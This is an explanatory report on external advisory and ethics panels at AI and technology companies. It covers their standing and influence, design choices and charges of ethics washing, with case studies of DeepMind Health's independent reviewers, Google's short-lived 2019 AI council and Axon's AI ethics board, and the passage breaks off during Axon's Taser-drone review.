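# External advisory panels at AI developers: their standing, influence and effect on trust

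## What an advisory panel is and what it can do without binding power

An external advisory panel is a group of people from outside a company who give it advice that it may reject. Some panels meet regularly for years, and others disband after a single report. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have set up panels to advise them on artificial intelligence or on the online services they run. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and other police technology, has done so too. Members tend to be academics, doctors, lawyers and people from civil society groups.

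Several of these companies are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their decisions affect many people who have no say in them, and a panel is one way to bring in an outside view. But the company often pays for the advice, keeps the right to ignore it, and still expects the public to trust it more for having asked. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what the panel can do, which in turn depends on its position relative to the people who make the decisions.

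### Who decides in a company

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors, which has legal authority over the company. The board sets strategic priorities, oversees risk, and appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Management, meaning the chief executive and the staff who run the company day to day, makes most of the decisions about what to build, when to release it and whom to sell it to.

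An advisory panel is outside this chain of authority. It cannot dismiss anyone or stop a release, but it reports to a person or body that can. If it reports to a product team, it relies on that team to pass on criticism of the team's own work, whereas a panel that reports to the directors can advise people who can overrule management. Directors have their own reason to want this arrangement, because many of them work part-time and depend on management for information. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) argues that directors therefore need an independent ally inside the company, and that an ethics board could help fill that role.

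A few bodies can do more than advise. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's rulings on individual posts. These decisions are binding, meaning that the company has committed itself by contract or charter to carry them out. But Schuett and colleagues point out that if a company broke such a contract, the worst legal consequence would be liability for the breach, and the body still could not force the company to act on its decision.

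### Standing and influence

A panel's standing is what it is entitled to: being consulted, seeing information, reaching the board of directors, publishing, and receiving a reply. Its influence is the change in a company's decisions that would not have happened without its advice. An outsider can often establish a panel's standing by reading a charter or an announcement. Influence is much harder to establish because it involves a comparison with events that never took place. A panel may have a charter and meet often without changing any decision, while informal advice from one person the chief executive trusts may change a good deal.

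Panels give most of their advice in private. If management drops a plan after a panel objects, outsiders may never learn that the plan existed, and the panel gets no credit. A company can just as easily credit its panel with a change it had already decided to make. Management also chooses what to bring to a panel, and may soften a proposal beforehand because it expects an objection. The panel would then have had some influence, but there would be almost no evidence of it.

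Public changes of course are also ambiguous evidence of a panel's influence, because several groups usually push in the same direction. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarizes a paper on corporate governance by Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum that gives two examples. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify drone video, after workers leaked information about it to the press and then signed an open letter against it. Several companies changed their facial recognition practices after research by nonprofit groups encouraged protest by workers and investors, and the 2020 demonstrations against racism and police brutality added public pressure. If one of these companies had also had a panel advising the same change, it would have been very difficult to work out how much the panel contributed.

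Good evidence of a panel's influence would be a dated recommendation, specific enough to check, followed by a decision that departs from what the company had been preparing to do. An insider's account of why the company changed its plans would strengthen it. Companies could make such evidence easier to find. Leaders at the drug company Merck can reject the advice of its digital ethics panel, but governance rules require them to explain each rejection in writing, according to *Is your executive energy built for the boardroom?*, from the Swiss business school IMD.

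### A toolbox of design choices

Schuett and colleagues offer their paper as a toolbox for companies. They use "ethics board" for any "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which includes committees of employees and bodies with binding powers as well as advisory panels. They discuss the options for five design choices, with reasons and examples, but do not test which designs work or recommend a single one.

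Designing a panel starts with choosing its responsibilities. It could advise directors on research priorities, commercial strategy, partnerships or fundraising. It could review new models and research papers before release, help assess particular risks, check how the company manages risk in general, or interpret the company's ethical principles. It could also act as a contact for whistleblowers. None of these tasks strictly requires binding power, but some depend heavily on timing. Schuett and colleagues call the decision to deploy a system a decisive moment, and a panel can advise on that decision only if it learns of the release beforehand.

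A company can set up a separate legal entity, tied to it by contract, or a committee of its own employees. The separate entity is more independent but slower to learn how the company works. The committee finds information more easily, but senior management can disband it at will. An advisory panel may have the drawbacks of both. If the company recruits outsiders one by one, they lack an employee's knowledge of the company and have no organisation of their own to protect them.

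Schuett and colleagues treat membership as the choice most likely to make a panel fail. They suggest that a special committee should often pick the initial members, and that the panel will be more independent if it fills later vacancies itself, since the company could otherwise change the panel's direction over time. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, and a disagreement over substance should never count as one. Seniority matters more when a panel can only advise, because directors and managers are more likely to listen to people of high standing in their field. Famous members carry a risk, however, because the company may want them mainly for publicity. A member who gives an hour or two a week can comment on a general policy but will struggle to examine a complicated model before its release.

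Decision-making covers voting rules, quorums and record-keeping. A panel that needs a very large majority will tend towards inaction, and one that can meet only when the company calls it cannot respond to an emergency. For a panel that only advises, the most important rules are probably those on who writes down the advice and who may read it.

The last of the five, resources, covers money, information and outside expertise. A company that pays a panel directly can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that the company funds several years in advance. Information is harder to secure because the company may withhold facts, deliver them late or bury them in long documents, sometimes without meaning to. The paper recommends checking several sources against each other, including internal auditors, outside auditors and a few trusted employees.

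### Four indirect means of pressure

Nobody can compel a company to take a panel's advice, but ignoring it can harm the company. Schuett and colleagues name four ways this might happen: the panel publishes its views, members resign or threaten to, employees protest or threaten to leave, and shareholders put pressure on the company. Panel members control only the first two, and employees and shareholders will act on the advice only if they hear of it.

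**Publicity** requires permission to speak, facts worth reporting and an audience whose opinion matters to the company. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argued that companies serving the general public, such as Google, are more exposed to public opinion than those with a few large clients, such as the data-analysis company Palantir. Belfield also observed that nondisclosure agreements limit what technology workers can say in public, even after they leave. A panel member who has signed one faces much the same limits.

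**Resignation** needs no one's permission, but to have an effect, it requires that the company value its association with the members and that the public learn why they left. It has more effect when many members resign, as nine of the eleven on Axon's panel did in 2022. But members who resign lose whatever access the panel had, and they can't use resignation as leverage again. A threat to resign may therefore achieve more than resigning, provided that the company believes it and still has time to change course.

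**Employee protest** works to the extent that a company needs its staff. Belfield analysed it as bargaining, in which each side's strength depends on how much harm it can do to the other and withstand itself. AI specialists were scarce and hard to replace, and a shared culture helped them act together, but low union membership and nondisclosure agreements weakened their position. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. In the best-known success, some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven in April 2018, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) draws on Belfield's account to argue that AI workers can still influence what companies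 build.

More recent events at Google are less encouraging. In April 2026 more than 600 employees, many of them at its AI laboratory DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They argued that secrecy would keep Google's own representatives from knowing how the military used the technology, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google signed a contract for classified work the same day. A spokesperson described the contract as an extension of an agreement from the previous November, so the letter may have come too late. OpenAI had also signed a deal for classified work that February, which probably made staying out less attractive to Google. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind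 over its military contracts, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, but one departure falls far short of the collective threat Belfield had in mind.

Shareholder pressure depends on who holds the votes. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, insiders such as the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a large share of them. A 2025 resolution asking for data on the company's human rights checks won about 11.9% of independent votes but only 4.5% of the total, according to CNA's *Alphabet investors push for safeguards on use of its cloud, AI tech*. In April 2026, a group of investors managing $1.15 trillion asked for a meeting about how Alphabet controls governments' use of its technology. They held about $2.2 billion of its shares, a very small part of the company. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*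 (Nolan, 2026) reports that the fund has since backed the campaign. Such support makes it more embarrassing for Alphabet to refuse, but the founders keep their voting power.

The employees and the investors both complained that they could not find out, or could not be sure of finding out, how governments were using Google's technology. A panel that had that information and was free to publish it could have helped both groups.

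### An added layer, or ethics washing

Schuett and colleagues think that other parts of a company could do everything an ethics board does, and that most boards support or duplicate existing work. They see a board as an additional "layer of defense", inefficient but worth having where the stakes are high. Their reasoning is that several imperfect checks catch more errors than one. This works best when the checks miss different errors, but a panel that knows only what management has told it will tend to miss what management missed.

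A panel could also weaken the existing layers of oversight. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the panel's work. This would be worst where the panel has the time or skill only for a quick check. They believe that clear expectations and suitable incentives could reduce the problem, which they present as a possibility, without giving a case in which it happened.

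Other critics doubt that companies want the advice. Ethics washing means using ethical statements or bodies to improve a company's image without changing what it does. The AI researcher Ben Wagner used the term for a trend across the technology industry in 2019, when Google dissolved a new advisory council after protests over its membership. In the Times-Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019), Wagner argued that an ethics board is not enough without an institutional framework for accountability. The Press Herald reported that Wagner also wanted companies to adopt principles with binding commitments and accept external oversight. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics washing as treating ethics as a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint, while product plans, release cycles and partnerships shape the real decisions.

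A charge of ethics washing holds only if a company advertises its panel to improve its image and also fails to act on the panel's advice. Outsiders can test this without guessing at motives, by comparing what the company announced with what it then did. A panel's lack of binding power therefore doesn't prove the charge. But to clear itself, the company has to show that the panel influenced its decisions, and most of the evidence for that is private.

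Defenders of weak panels reply that outsiders know many things that companies don't. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whom Google had appointed to the 2019 council, hoped that the company really did want help with hard problems and thought it should find another way to get it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, gives this view some support. In a growing number of the studies, developers turned to outside specialists for problems they could hardly have identified or solved alone. In health care, clinicians and medical ethicists checked whether systems were safe and clinically relevant, and some told developers that the rush to market conflicted with patient care. Such advice can change a decision because it is correct and new to management.

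The same review describes plenty of obstacles. Good experts are expensive and busy, and in two of the studies, attempts to involve them in evaluating models failed because of budgets and timetables, although the internal teams wanted their help. Privacy rules made it hard for developers to share health data with the doctors advising them. Formal review boards are still rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. Most of the evidence predates generative AI or doesn't cover it, and Deng and colleagues call for studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The knowledge argument applies to a company that would act differently if it knew more, but is not much use against one that already knows and has other priorities.

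How far a particular panel escapes these objections depends on its record. The relevant facts are who chose the members and who could remove them, what they saw of the company's plans and data, and whether the company consulted them before or after it decided. It also matters whom they reported to, what they could publish without the company's consent, and what the company did differently because of them.

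## Two panels at Google: DeepMind's health reviewers and the 2019 ethics council

From 2016 to 2018, a panel of nine reviewers examined the health work of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. The reviewers had wide access and could publish what they liked, but the panel ended when the work moved to Google. In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight advisers on AI ethics, but closed it nine days later, before its first meeting.

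### The dispute over patient data

In July 2015, clinicians from the Royal Free, a group of public hospitals in London, approached DeepMind about building software with their patients' data. The result was Streams, a phone app for treating acute kidney injury, which is sudden damage to the kidneys. The condition has few early symptoms, so doctors rely on blood tests to detect it. The National Health Service (NHS) already had a standard formula for spotting dangerous results, and Streams, which used no AI, sent the alerts to a clinician's phone. To test the app, the Royal Free sent DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients in the autumn of 2015, according to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). The records went back five years.

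Nobody had asked or told the patients whose records DeepMind held. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, reconstructed how the public found out. DeepMind announced its work with the Royal Free on 24 February 2016 without saying how much data it held or of what kind, and *New Scientist* revealed both on 29 April. The contract also allowed much more than DeepMind had announced, including tools for diagnosing and treating many conditions besides kidney injury. DeepMind promised never to link the records to Google accounts, but Powles and Hodson found little or no legal basis for that promise in the agreements.

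The legal argument was mostly about consent. British hospitals may share identifiable records without a patient's explicit consent when the purpose is that patient's direct care. DeepMind and the Royal Free relied on this rule for the whole dataset. But according to the Royal Free, kidney injury affects only a little more than one inpatient in six. The dataset also included records of people who had left hospital years earlier. Powles and Hodson thought direct care could not justify sharing all of these records.

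DeepMind had announced its independent reviewers in February 2016, together with Streams. Accounts of the motive differ. Research Professional News described the panel as a response to concerns about the Royal Free data. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, maintained that DeepMind had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". The announcement did come two months before the New Scientist article. Julian Huppert, the former member of Parliament who chaired the panel, offered a plausible explanation in *A New model for oversight of technology companies*, writing that DeepMind knew a Google company entering health care would attract criticism and wanted a watchdog in place.

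The reviewers first met in June 2016, after DeepMind had received the records the previous autumn, so they could examine the decision that caused the dispute but were too late to advise against it.

### Freedom to look and to publish

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who led its health work, chose all nine reviewers himself. He decided which fields he needed, then looked for people in those fields with a reputation for integrity and plain speaking. He wrote in the panel's first report that the company needed people "to yell at us". None of the reviewers had worked with him before. Besides Huppert, the panel included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist.

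DeepMind gave its health reviewers unusually generous terms. They signed a short pledge instead of a nondisclosure agreement, although Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some persuading. They could speak freely to the press, elected their own chair and set their own agenda. They also had almost unrestricted access to the health unit, including unredacted copies of its contracts. Their one obligation was to publish an annual report, and according to Huppert, DeepMind had no say in what they wrote.

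DeepMind also gave the panel £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom the reviewers could hire without the company's approval. The panel spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to cover the difference. Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, praised the budget, the access and the absence of nondisclosure agreements in comments to the Science Media Centre, and urged other companies with sensitive data to do the same.

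The reviewers at first worked without pay, as a sign of independence. By July 2017 they had concluded that this could not last, because some were losing money by serving and those whose employers would not donate their time struggled to do the work. They considered asking a foundation to pay them, which would have kept them further from DeepMind, but thought people might ask why a third party should save DeepMind money. They also considered donations to charity in place of fees. They eventually preferred a modest payment from DeepMind, which each reviewer could keep or pass on. DeepMind agreed to £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS.

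The reviewers discovered only later that refusing secrecy limited what they could find out. They had a right to information from inside DeepMind Health, but some facts about the parent company, Alphabet, were available only to people who had signed nondisclosure agreements. Huppert wrote that the panel therefore couldn't learn what was happening at that level. This mattered because the decision that ended the panel concerned DeepMind's place within Alphabet.

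### The first report and DeepMind's reply

The panel called the use of Royal Free data the most important question before it, and hired Peter Wainman, a technology lawyer at Mills & Reeve, to examine DeepMind's part. DeepMind's legal position depended largely on whether it was a data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the legal duties, or a data processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had been only a processor and found no evidence that it had breached confidence or its contracts. The reviewers inferred that any remaining legal problem belonged to the Royal Free, which was outside their remit, and declined to comment on it. On this point, they criticized DeepMind only for a lack of clarity in the original agreement, which the two parties had already replaced.

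Powles and Hodson had written a few months earlier that DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, because it had so much discretion over how to handle the data. In July 2017, just before the panel's report appeared, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The regulator treated DeepMind as a processor, in agreement with the panel's lawyer. The panel's legal advice was therefore sound, but it was too narrow to help readers much in judging whether DeepMind had behaved well. Suleyman and King were more critical of their own company than the reviewers had been, conceding that it had underestimated both the rules on patient data and the public's fears, and had thought too little about its accountability to patients.

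The reviewers called for a new mechanism to let companies test products without compromising confidential information. medConfidential, a privacy campaign group, replied that such processes already existed and that DeepMind had used none of them. Quartz reported after a press briefing that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to health data. The nine reviewers had full access, but this evidently did not ensure that they fully understood a complicated business they were reviewing in their spare time.

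The panel did better on narrower questions. It invited three security companies to bid and chose First Base Technologies, which spent two weeks examining the app, the servers and the data centre. The firm found eleven weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published the firm's reports. Huppert later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar audit. According to Huppert, Microsoft said it didn't need one because it already knew its software was secure.

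The panel also asked the relevant medical royal colleges, the professional bodies for doctors, to suggest specialists who could judge whether each DeepMind project would be useful in practice. The specialists liked the technology but thought the company had underestimated how hard it would be to introduce. Streams had worked at the Royal Free partly because enthusiastic staff helped to design it, and the reviewers feared that other hospitals would see it as imposed from outside. Hu-Tech, a consultancy on human error and product design, found that clinicians could not use the screen while wearing surgical gloves. It also recommended adding a warning for lost signal and changing an ambiguous button that clinicians used to indicate whether they would see a patient.

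DeepMind replied topic by topic in DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), promising to publish all its future NHS contracts with minimal redactions, fix the security weaknesses and improve its work with the public. It had already met many of the royal colleges after earlier comments from the panel. On some points its tone was conciliatory but it conceded nothing of substance. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to consider how hospitals might use records from Streams to monitor staff or as evidence in court. DeepMind replied that other hospital software already timestamped staff actions, and promised only to keep following industry guidelines.

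A year later, the second report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) checked these promises. DeepMind had built the lost-signal warning and replaced the ambiguous button with one offering three options. It had also published further hospital contracts and created a user group of more than 50 patients and carers. The panel described public engagement as the area of "most radical transformation". It still criticised DeepMind for having no proper plan to follow up its priorities for involving patients, and for rewarding participants with shopping vouchers, which it thought unfair to the poorest.

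This is fairly good evidence of influence. The button and the warning trace to dated, specific recommendations, and the panel later checked whether the company had acted on them. But DeepMind had its own reasons to make Streams easier to use and to improve relations with patients, so it may have done some of this without the panel. Advice that would have restricted the company or its owner was a harder test of the panel's influence.

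### The warning about Alphabet

The second report contained advice of that kind. The reviewers set out twelve principles for companies in health technology, including transparency, reasonable profit and the avoidance of monopoly. DeepMind agreed to let them judge it against the list every year. The reviewers then asked how DeepMind Health intended to make money and learned that the company had not decided. They urged it to publish its plans, because people would otherwise suspect a hidden motive. They also warned against locking hospitals into Streams even when a competitor was better or cheaper.

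The reviewers' greatest concern was DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. DeepMind had promised more than the law required, and they asked what would become of those promises if Alphabet gave different orders or a new chief executive took over. They said one promise was already unclear, because DeepMind's website stated that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel thought the cloud was secure, but wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what the promise meant. It recommended entrenching the unit's separation from Alphabet, so that its commitments would survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

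King (2018) replied to the reviewers on 15 June in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*. He said the company would share its ideas on the business model once they were further along. On data, he pointed to the contracts that left hospitals in control and promised to look for ways to make that legal position clearer. He did not propose a way to bind a future owner to the voluntary promises.

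Meanwhile, DeepMind had gained more control over the panel. In 2017 it had accepted the reviewers' proposal of staggered three-year terms. The 2018 report instead described one-year terms, with a suggested maximum of three years that DeepMind could extend. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members together, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say. The reviewers also agreed to give the company five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. Such notice gives a company a fair chance to correct mistakes and doesn't prevent criticism. The final say over appointments was more serious, because it let DeepMind change the character of the panel within a few years.

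On 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They said Google's scale would help them take the app to nurses and doctors everywhere, and repeated that hospitals would keep control of patient data, but did not mention DeepMind's health reviewers. DeepMind then confirmed that it would scrap the review panel in its existing form, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. The company considered the panel too focused on Britain and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business.

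That is a reasonable argument for changing the panel's membership but a weak one for having no panel, which, according to Huppert, was the result. The research side of DeepMind Health returned to the main laboratory, the clinical side moved to Google Health, and neither adopted an equivalent panel. Five months earlier, the reviewers had warned that the owners could undo the company's voluntary commitments. The panel was one of those commitments, and nothing in its terms obliged a new owner to keep it.

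Huppert called the experiment a mixed bag. He was sure that the panel had improved DeepMind Health, and believed that some of the improvements outlasted the panel. He thought the reviewers had made some progress towards showing that the company was trustworthy, but had not succeeded. He partly blamed the press, because journalists had seen so many sanitised reports that they treated each published criticism as a sign of something worse. The panel had also lacked time and public profile. He also asked, but did not answer, why the public should have accepted these nine people as its proxies.

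### Nine days in 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google launched the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It had published a set of AI principles the previous June, after the staff protest over Project Maven, and wanted outside views on hard cases such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, announced four meetings during the year, starting in April, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Google would then publish a summary of the discussions, due at the end of 2019 according to The Japan Times (2019). Walker said he wanted to see what agenda the members would set, according to IT Pro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*.

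Five of the eight members were academics:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath
- De Kai, a language-technology researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the University of Oxford

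The other three were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Walker's post included none of the guarantees that DeepMind had given its health reviewers. It specified no budget or access to internal documents, and it did not commit Google to replying to the council's advice. Walker encouraged members to share general lessons in their other work, but Google would publish the summary itself. These omissions drew much less attention than the list of members.

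Most of the objections concerned James. Gay City News' *Google Employees Slam Heritage Foundation Prez’s New Role* described her opposition to the Equality Act, a proposed US law banning discrimination against LGBTQ people, which she claimed would open women's bathrooms and sports teams to "biological males". Critics also objected to Gibbens, whose drone company works in defence as well as energy. An Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post noted that her appointment had revived worries about military uses of Google's AI.

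Acquisti resigned within the first week. Business Insider reported that he did not think the council was "the right forum for me" to do this important work. On Monday, 1 April, after he had left, a group of employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter demanding James's removal. Kowitt (2019) covered the letter the same day in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*.

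The number of signatures grew quickly. Business Insider counted more than 500 employees, and on 2 April, Silicon Republic's *Staff protest anti-LGBTQ member of Google's AI ethics council* (2019) put the number above 1,000. It eventually reached nearly 2,500, according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*. Gay City News described the signatories as Google employees and others in the technology industry, so the total may include people from outside Google.

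Google closed the council on Thursday, 4 April. Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019) reports the company's statement that "in the current environment" the council "can't function as we wanted" and that Google was "going back to the drawing board". Google did not explain why it had closed the whole council when the petition asked for the removal of one member. Dismissing James would probably have provoked a second dispute, with conservatives, and would have shown that employees could veto appointments.

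### Choosing people whom others will accept

There was a serious case for a politically broad council. People of every political persuasion use Google's products, and advisers who all shared its staff's outlook could easily miss many users' objections. Conservatives would also have had little reason to trust a council like that. According to the signatories, Google's defence was that James brought "diversity of thought". Bryson, who described herself as a liberal, also said in KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that political diversity made sense and that she did not believe the council was just for show. But in a remark quoted in IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*, she claimed to know worse about another member than about James.

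The signatories rejected the defence as a "weaponization of the language of diversity", in a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2019). They argued that giving James a seat on the council endorsed her views as a valid basis for Google's decisions. They also proposed a different principle for choosing members. In *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they wrote that AI's potential harms fall unevenly and follow old patterns of discrimination, so representatives of vulnerable communities should be at the centre of decisions.

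The two principles are less opposed than they seemed in the argument. A council could include both conservatives and people from the groups most exposed to harm, and someone who favours political breadth can still object to an adviser who campaigns against the legal protection of one of those groups. The harder disagreement is over what a seat means. Walker wrote that members represented only their individual perspectives, but Google had chosen every one of them, and the post listed their credentials without explaining how they were selected. Each name therefore looked like Google's judgement about whose opinion deserved a hearing. If an independent committee had picked the members under published criteria, Google could at least have defended the procedure instead of having to defend James.

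DeepMind's health panel had the same weakness but met the opposite complaint. Powles and Hodson doubted that people hand-picked by the company would hold views fundamentally at odds with it, and suspected that association with a successful technology company was itself a reward. They warned that, at worst, such a panel could crowd out truly independent critics. They wrote this before the panel had published anything. Its reports later gave readers more to judge the panel by, including a security audit and a legal opinion from experts DeepMind had not chosen. The reports also supported part of the complaint, because the reviewers were gentle with DeepMind on the Royal Free affair and much tougher about Alphabet.

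The 2019 council had done no work, so people could judge it only by its members. Stronger terms might have persuaded those who suspected a publicity exercise, but would hardly have satisfied the signatories, who objected to James having any say at all. Giving the council more power would, if anything, have made her appointment matter more to them. The health panel's members had won enough acceptance to do useful work for more than two years, but the panel failed because nobody outside the company had the standing to insist that the work continue.

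Google's employees showed more influence that week than the council ever had. One prominent employee said she was penalised soon afterwards. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research project and had helped organise a staff walkout in 2018, wrote that after the council closed, the company told her that her role would be "changed dramatically". According to the AI Now Institute, a research centre she co-founded, she would have had to give up her work on AI ethics and her position at the institute to stay at Google.

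When Google closed the ethics council in April 2019, it promised to "find different ways of getting outside opinions" but named none. Huppert observed that DeepMind and Google Health had adopted nothing like the old health panel, but the observation is undated and covers only those two parts of the company, so it does not show what arrangements Google has in 2026. Neither panel had a way of choosing members that did not depend on the company's favour, or a guarantee that it would outlast the next reorganisation. A successor would need both, even if it had the health panel's freedom to publish.

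## Axon's AI ethics board, 2018 to 2022

Axon sells police equipment, including Tasers, body cameras and software for storing digital evidence. It is not a frontier AI developer, but its advisory panel left an unusually full record: public reports, the count of a contested vote and a joint statement by the members who resigned. Axon set up the panel in 2018 and promised to consult it before launching ethically risky products. In June 2022 the company announced it would develop Taser-armed drones for schools, a use the panel had never reviewed. Nine of the twelve members resigned within days.

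### What Axon promised

The panel first met in April 2018. A year later it had eleven members from fields such as computer science, privacy, policing and civil liberties, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Their job was to advise Axon, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon picked the initial members, who suggested others for the panel to ratify. Three people joined in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*, and others left.

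Published counts of the panel's final size differ. Schuett and colleagues give eleven, which was the number in 2019, and Police Magazine gives thirteen. The nine members who resigned put it at twelve in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023). Their count is probably the most reliable, and it matches the panel's last vote of eight to four.

Members received $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of the two full meetings they attended. Some refused the meeting fee or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law, towards staffing the panel and preparing its first report. The centre's staff drafted agendas, ran discussions and read Axon's material in advance. The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the panel and later chaired it. Axon chose the centre, but the centre's staff worked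 for the university and did not depend on Axon for their careers.

The panel's standing rested on six operating principles, all written as commitments from Axon. The most important was to discuss new products with the panel "before launching a product that raises ethical concerns". Axon also promised to explain its algorithms, the data behind them and how people might misuse them. Employees with ethical concerns could take them to a member of the panel, who acted as ombudsperson.

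The principles did not require Axon to reply to the panel's advice, and the panel had to ask for a public response to its first report. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, regularly attended meetings, so he heard the advice directly. But if he rejected it, the principles gave the panel no way to appeal to the board of directors, which could overrule him.

Members signed nondisclosure agreements covering products under development. They could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but could never discuss one that Axon dropped before then. They therefore could not take credit for persuading Axon to drop a product before it became public. Members thought the restriction was a fair exchange for candid answers, and reported in 2019 that Axon had never refused them information.

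The agreements also deterred some of the people Axon most needed. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates it invited declined to join. In April 2018 about 40 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, wrote to the panel that an ethics process would have "no legitimacy" unless it put people from the most heavily policed communities at its centre. The panel printed the letter in its first report and admitted that its membership was not diverse enough. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had signed the letter. By 2022 the EFF's head of surveillance litigation, Jennifer Lynch, was a member of the panel, so it had evidently won some acceptance among its early critics.

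### Advice that Axon took

The panel's best-known success concerned face recognition. In June 2019 it concluded that the technology was too unreliable for body cameras and that its errors disproportionately affected women, young people and people of colour. It asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, which identifies a person by comparing a face with a database. Axon agreed the same day, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). Smith's own promise was narrower. He said in a statement quoted by Complex that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", which did not rule out research or later sales.

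The panel's effect here is hard to judge. It probably deserves much of the credit for Axon's public promise, but less for any change in what Axon was building. Axon had told the members that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, so there may have been nothing to cancel. The civil rights groups had also demanded a ban on real-time face recognition more than a year earlier. But Axon was the largest American maker of body cameras and had been studying the technology, and the promise made it harder for the company to follow a competitor into the market.

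The resigning members later listed other results in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), including Axon's withdrawal of a software tool that collected data from social media. This may be stronger evidence of influence than the promise on face recognition, since Axon gave up something it had made, but the account comes from the members and includes few details. They also credited themselves with Axon's support for legislation on licence plate readers, cameras that record passing cars. When Axon announced that it would enter that market, the panel called for regulation of the whole industry, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* reports that the company eventually changed how it deployed its readers.

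Much less is known about the advice Axon rejected. The resignation statement mentions "some prior occasions" without naming one, perhaps because of the nondisclosure agreements. One long disagreement did become public. The panel maintained that Axon's real customers were the communities that police serve, and that the company should design products to prevent misuse. Axon at first held that it could not dictate how police used what they bought. In 2019 the members believed management was listening. Three years later, in an interview quoted in *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022), Friedman described "a painful struggle to try to change the calculus there".

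### A year's work on an armed drone

Smith had proposed Taser-armed drones for schools in his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*. In 2021 Axon brought the panel a more general idea called ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. A subcommittee did research and questioned Axon's staff, and the full panel discussed the idea for over a year.

The members quickly ruled out some uses of a flying Taser, such as controlling crowds at protests. With Axon's consent, they focused on the use they found most persuasive, against an armed person confronting police. Tasers at the time had a maximum range of 25 feet, and officers usually had to be closer to hit reliably, so they often used guns instead. A flying Taser might save the life of someone officers would otherwise shoot.

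To make the debate concrete, the panel designed a trial with the strictest safeguards it could devise. A human would have to make each decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it was lawful and within policy. Officers would have to be at the scene, and the drone would film the whole incident. Police would need approval from a legislature before using ION, a condition that all but one member supported. Axon would also have to be able to disable the drones of an agency that misused them.

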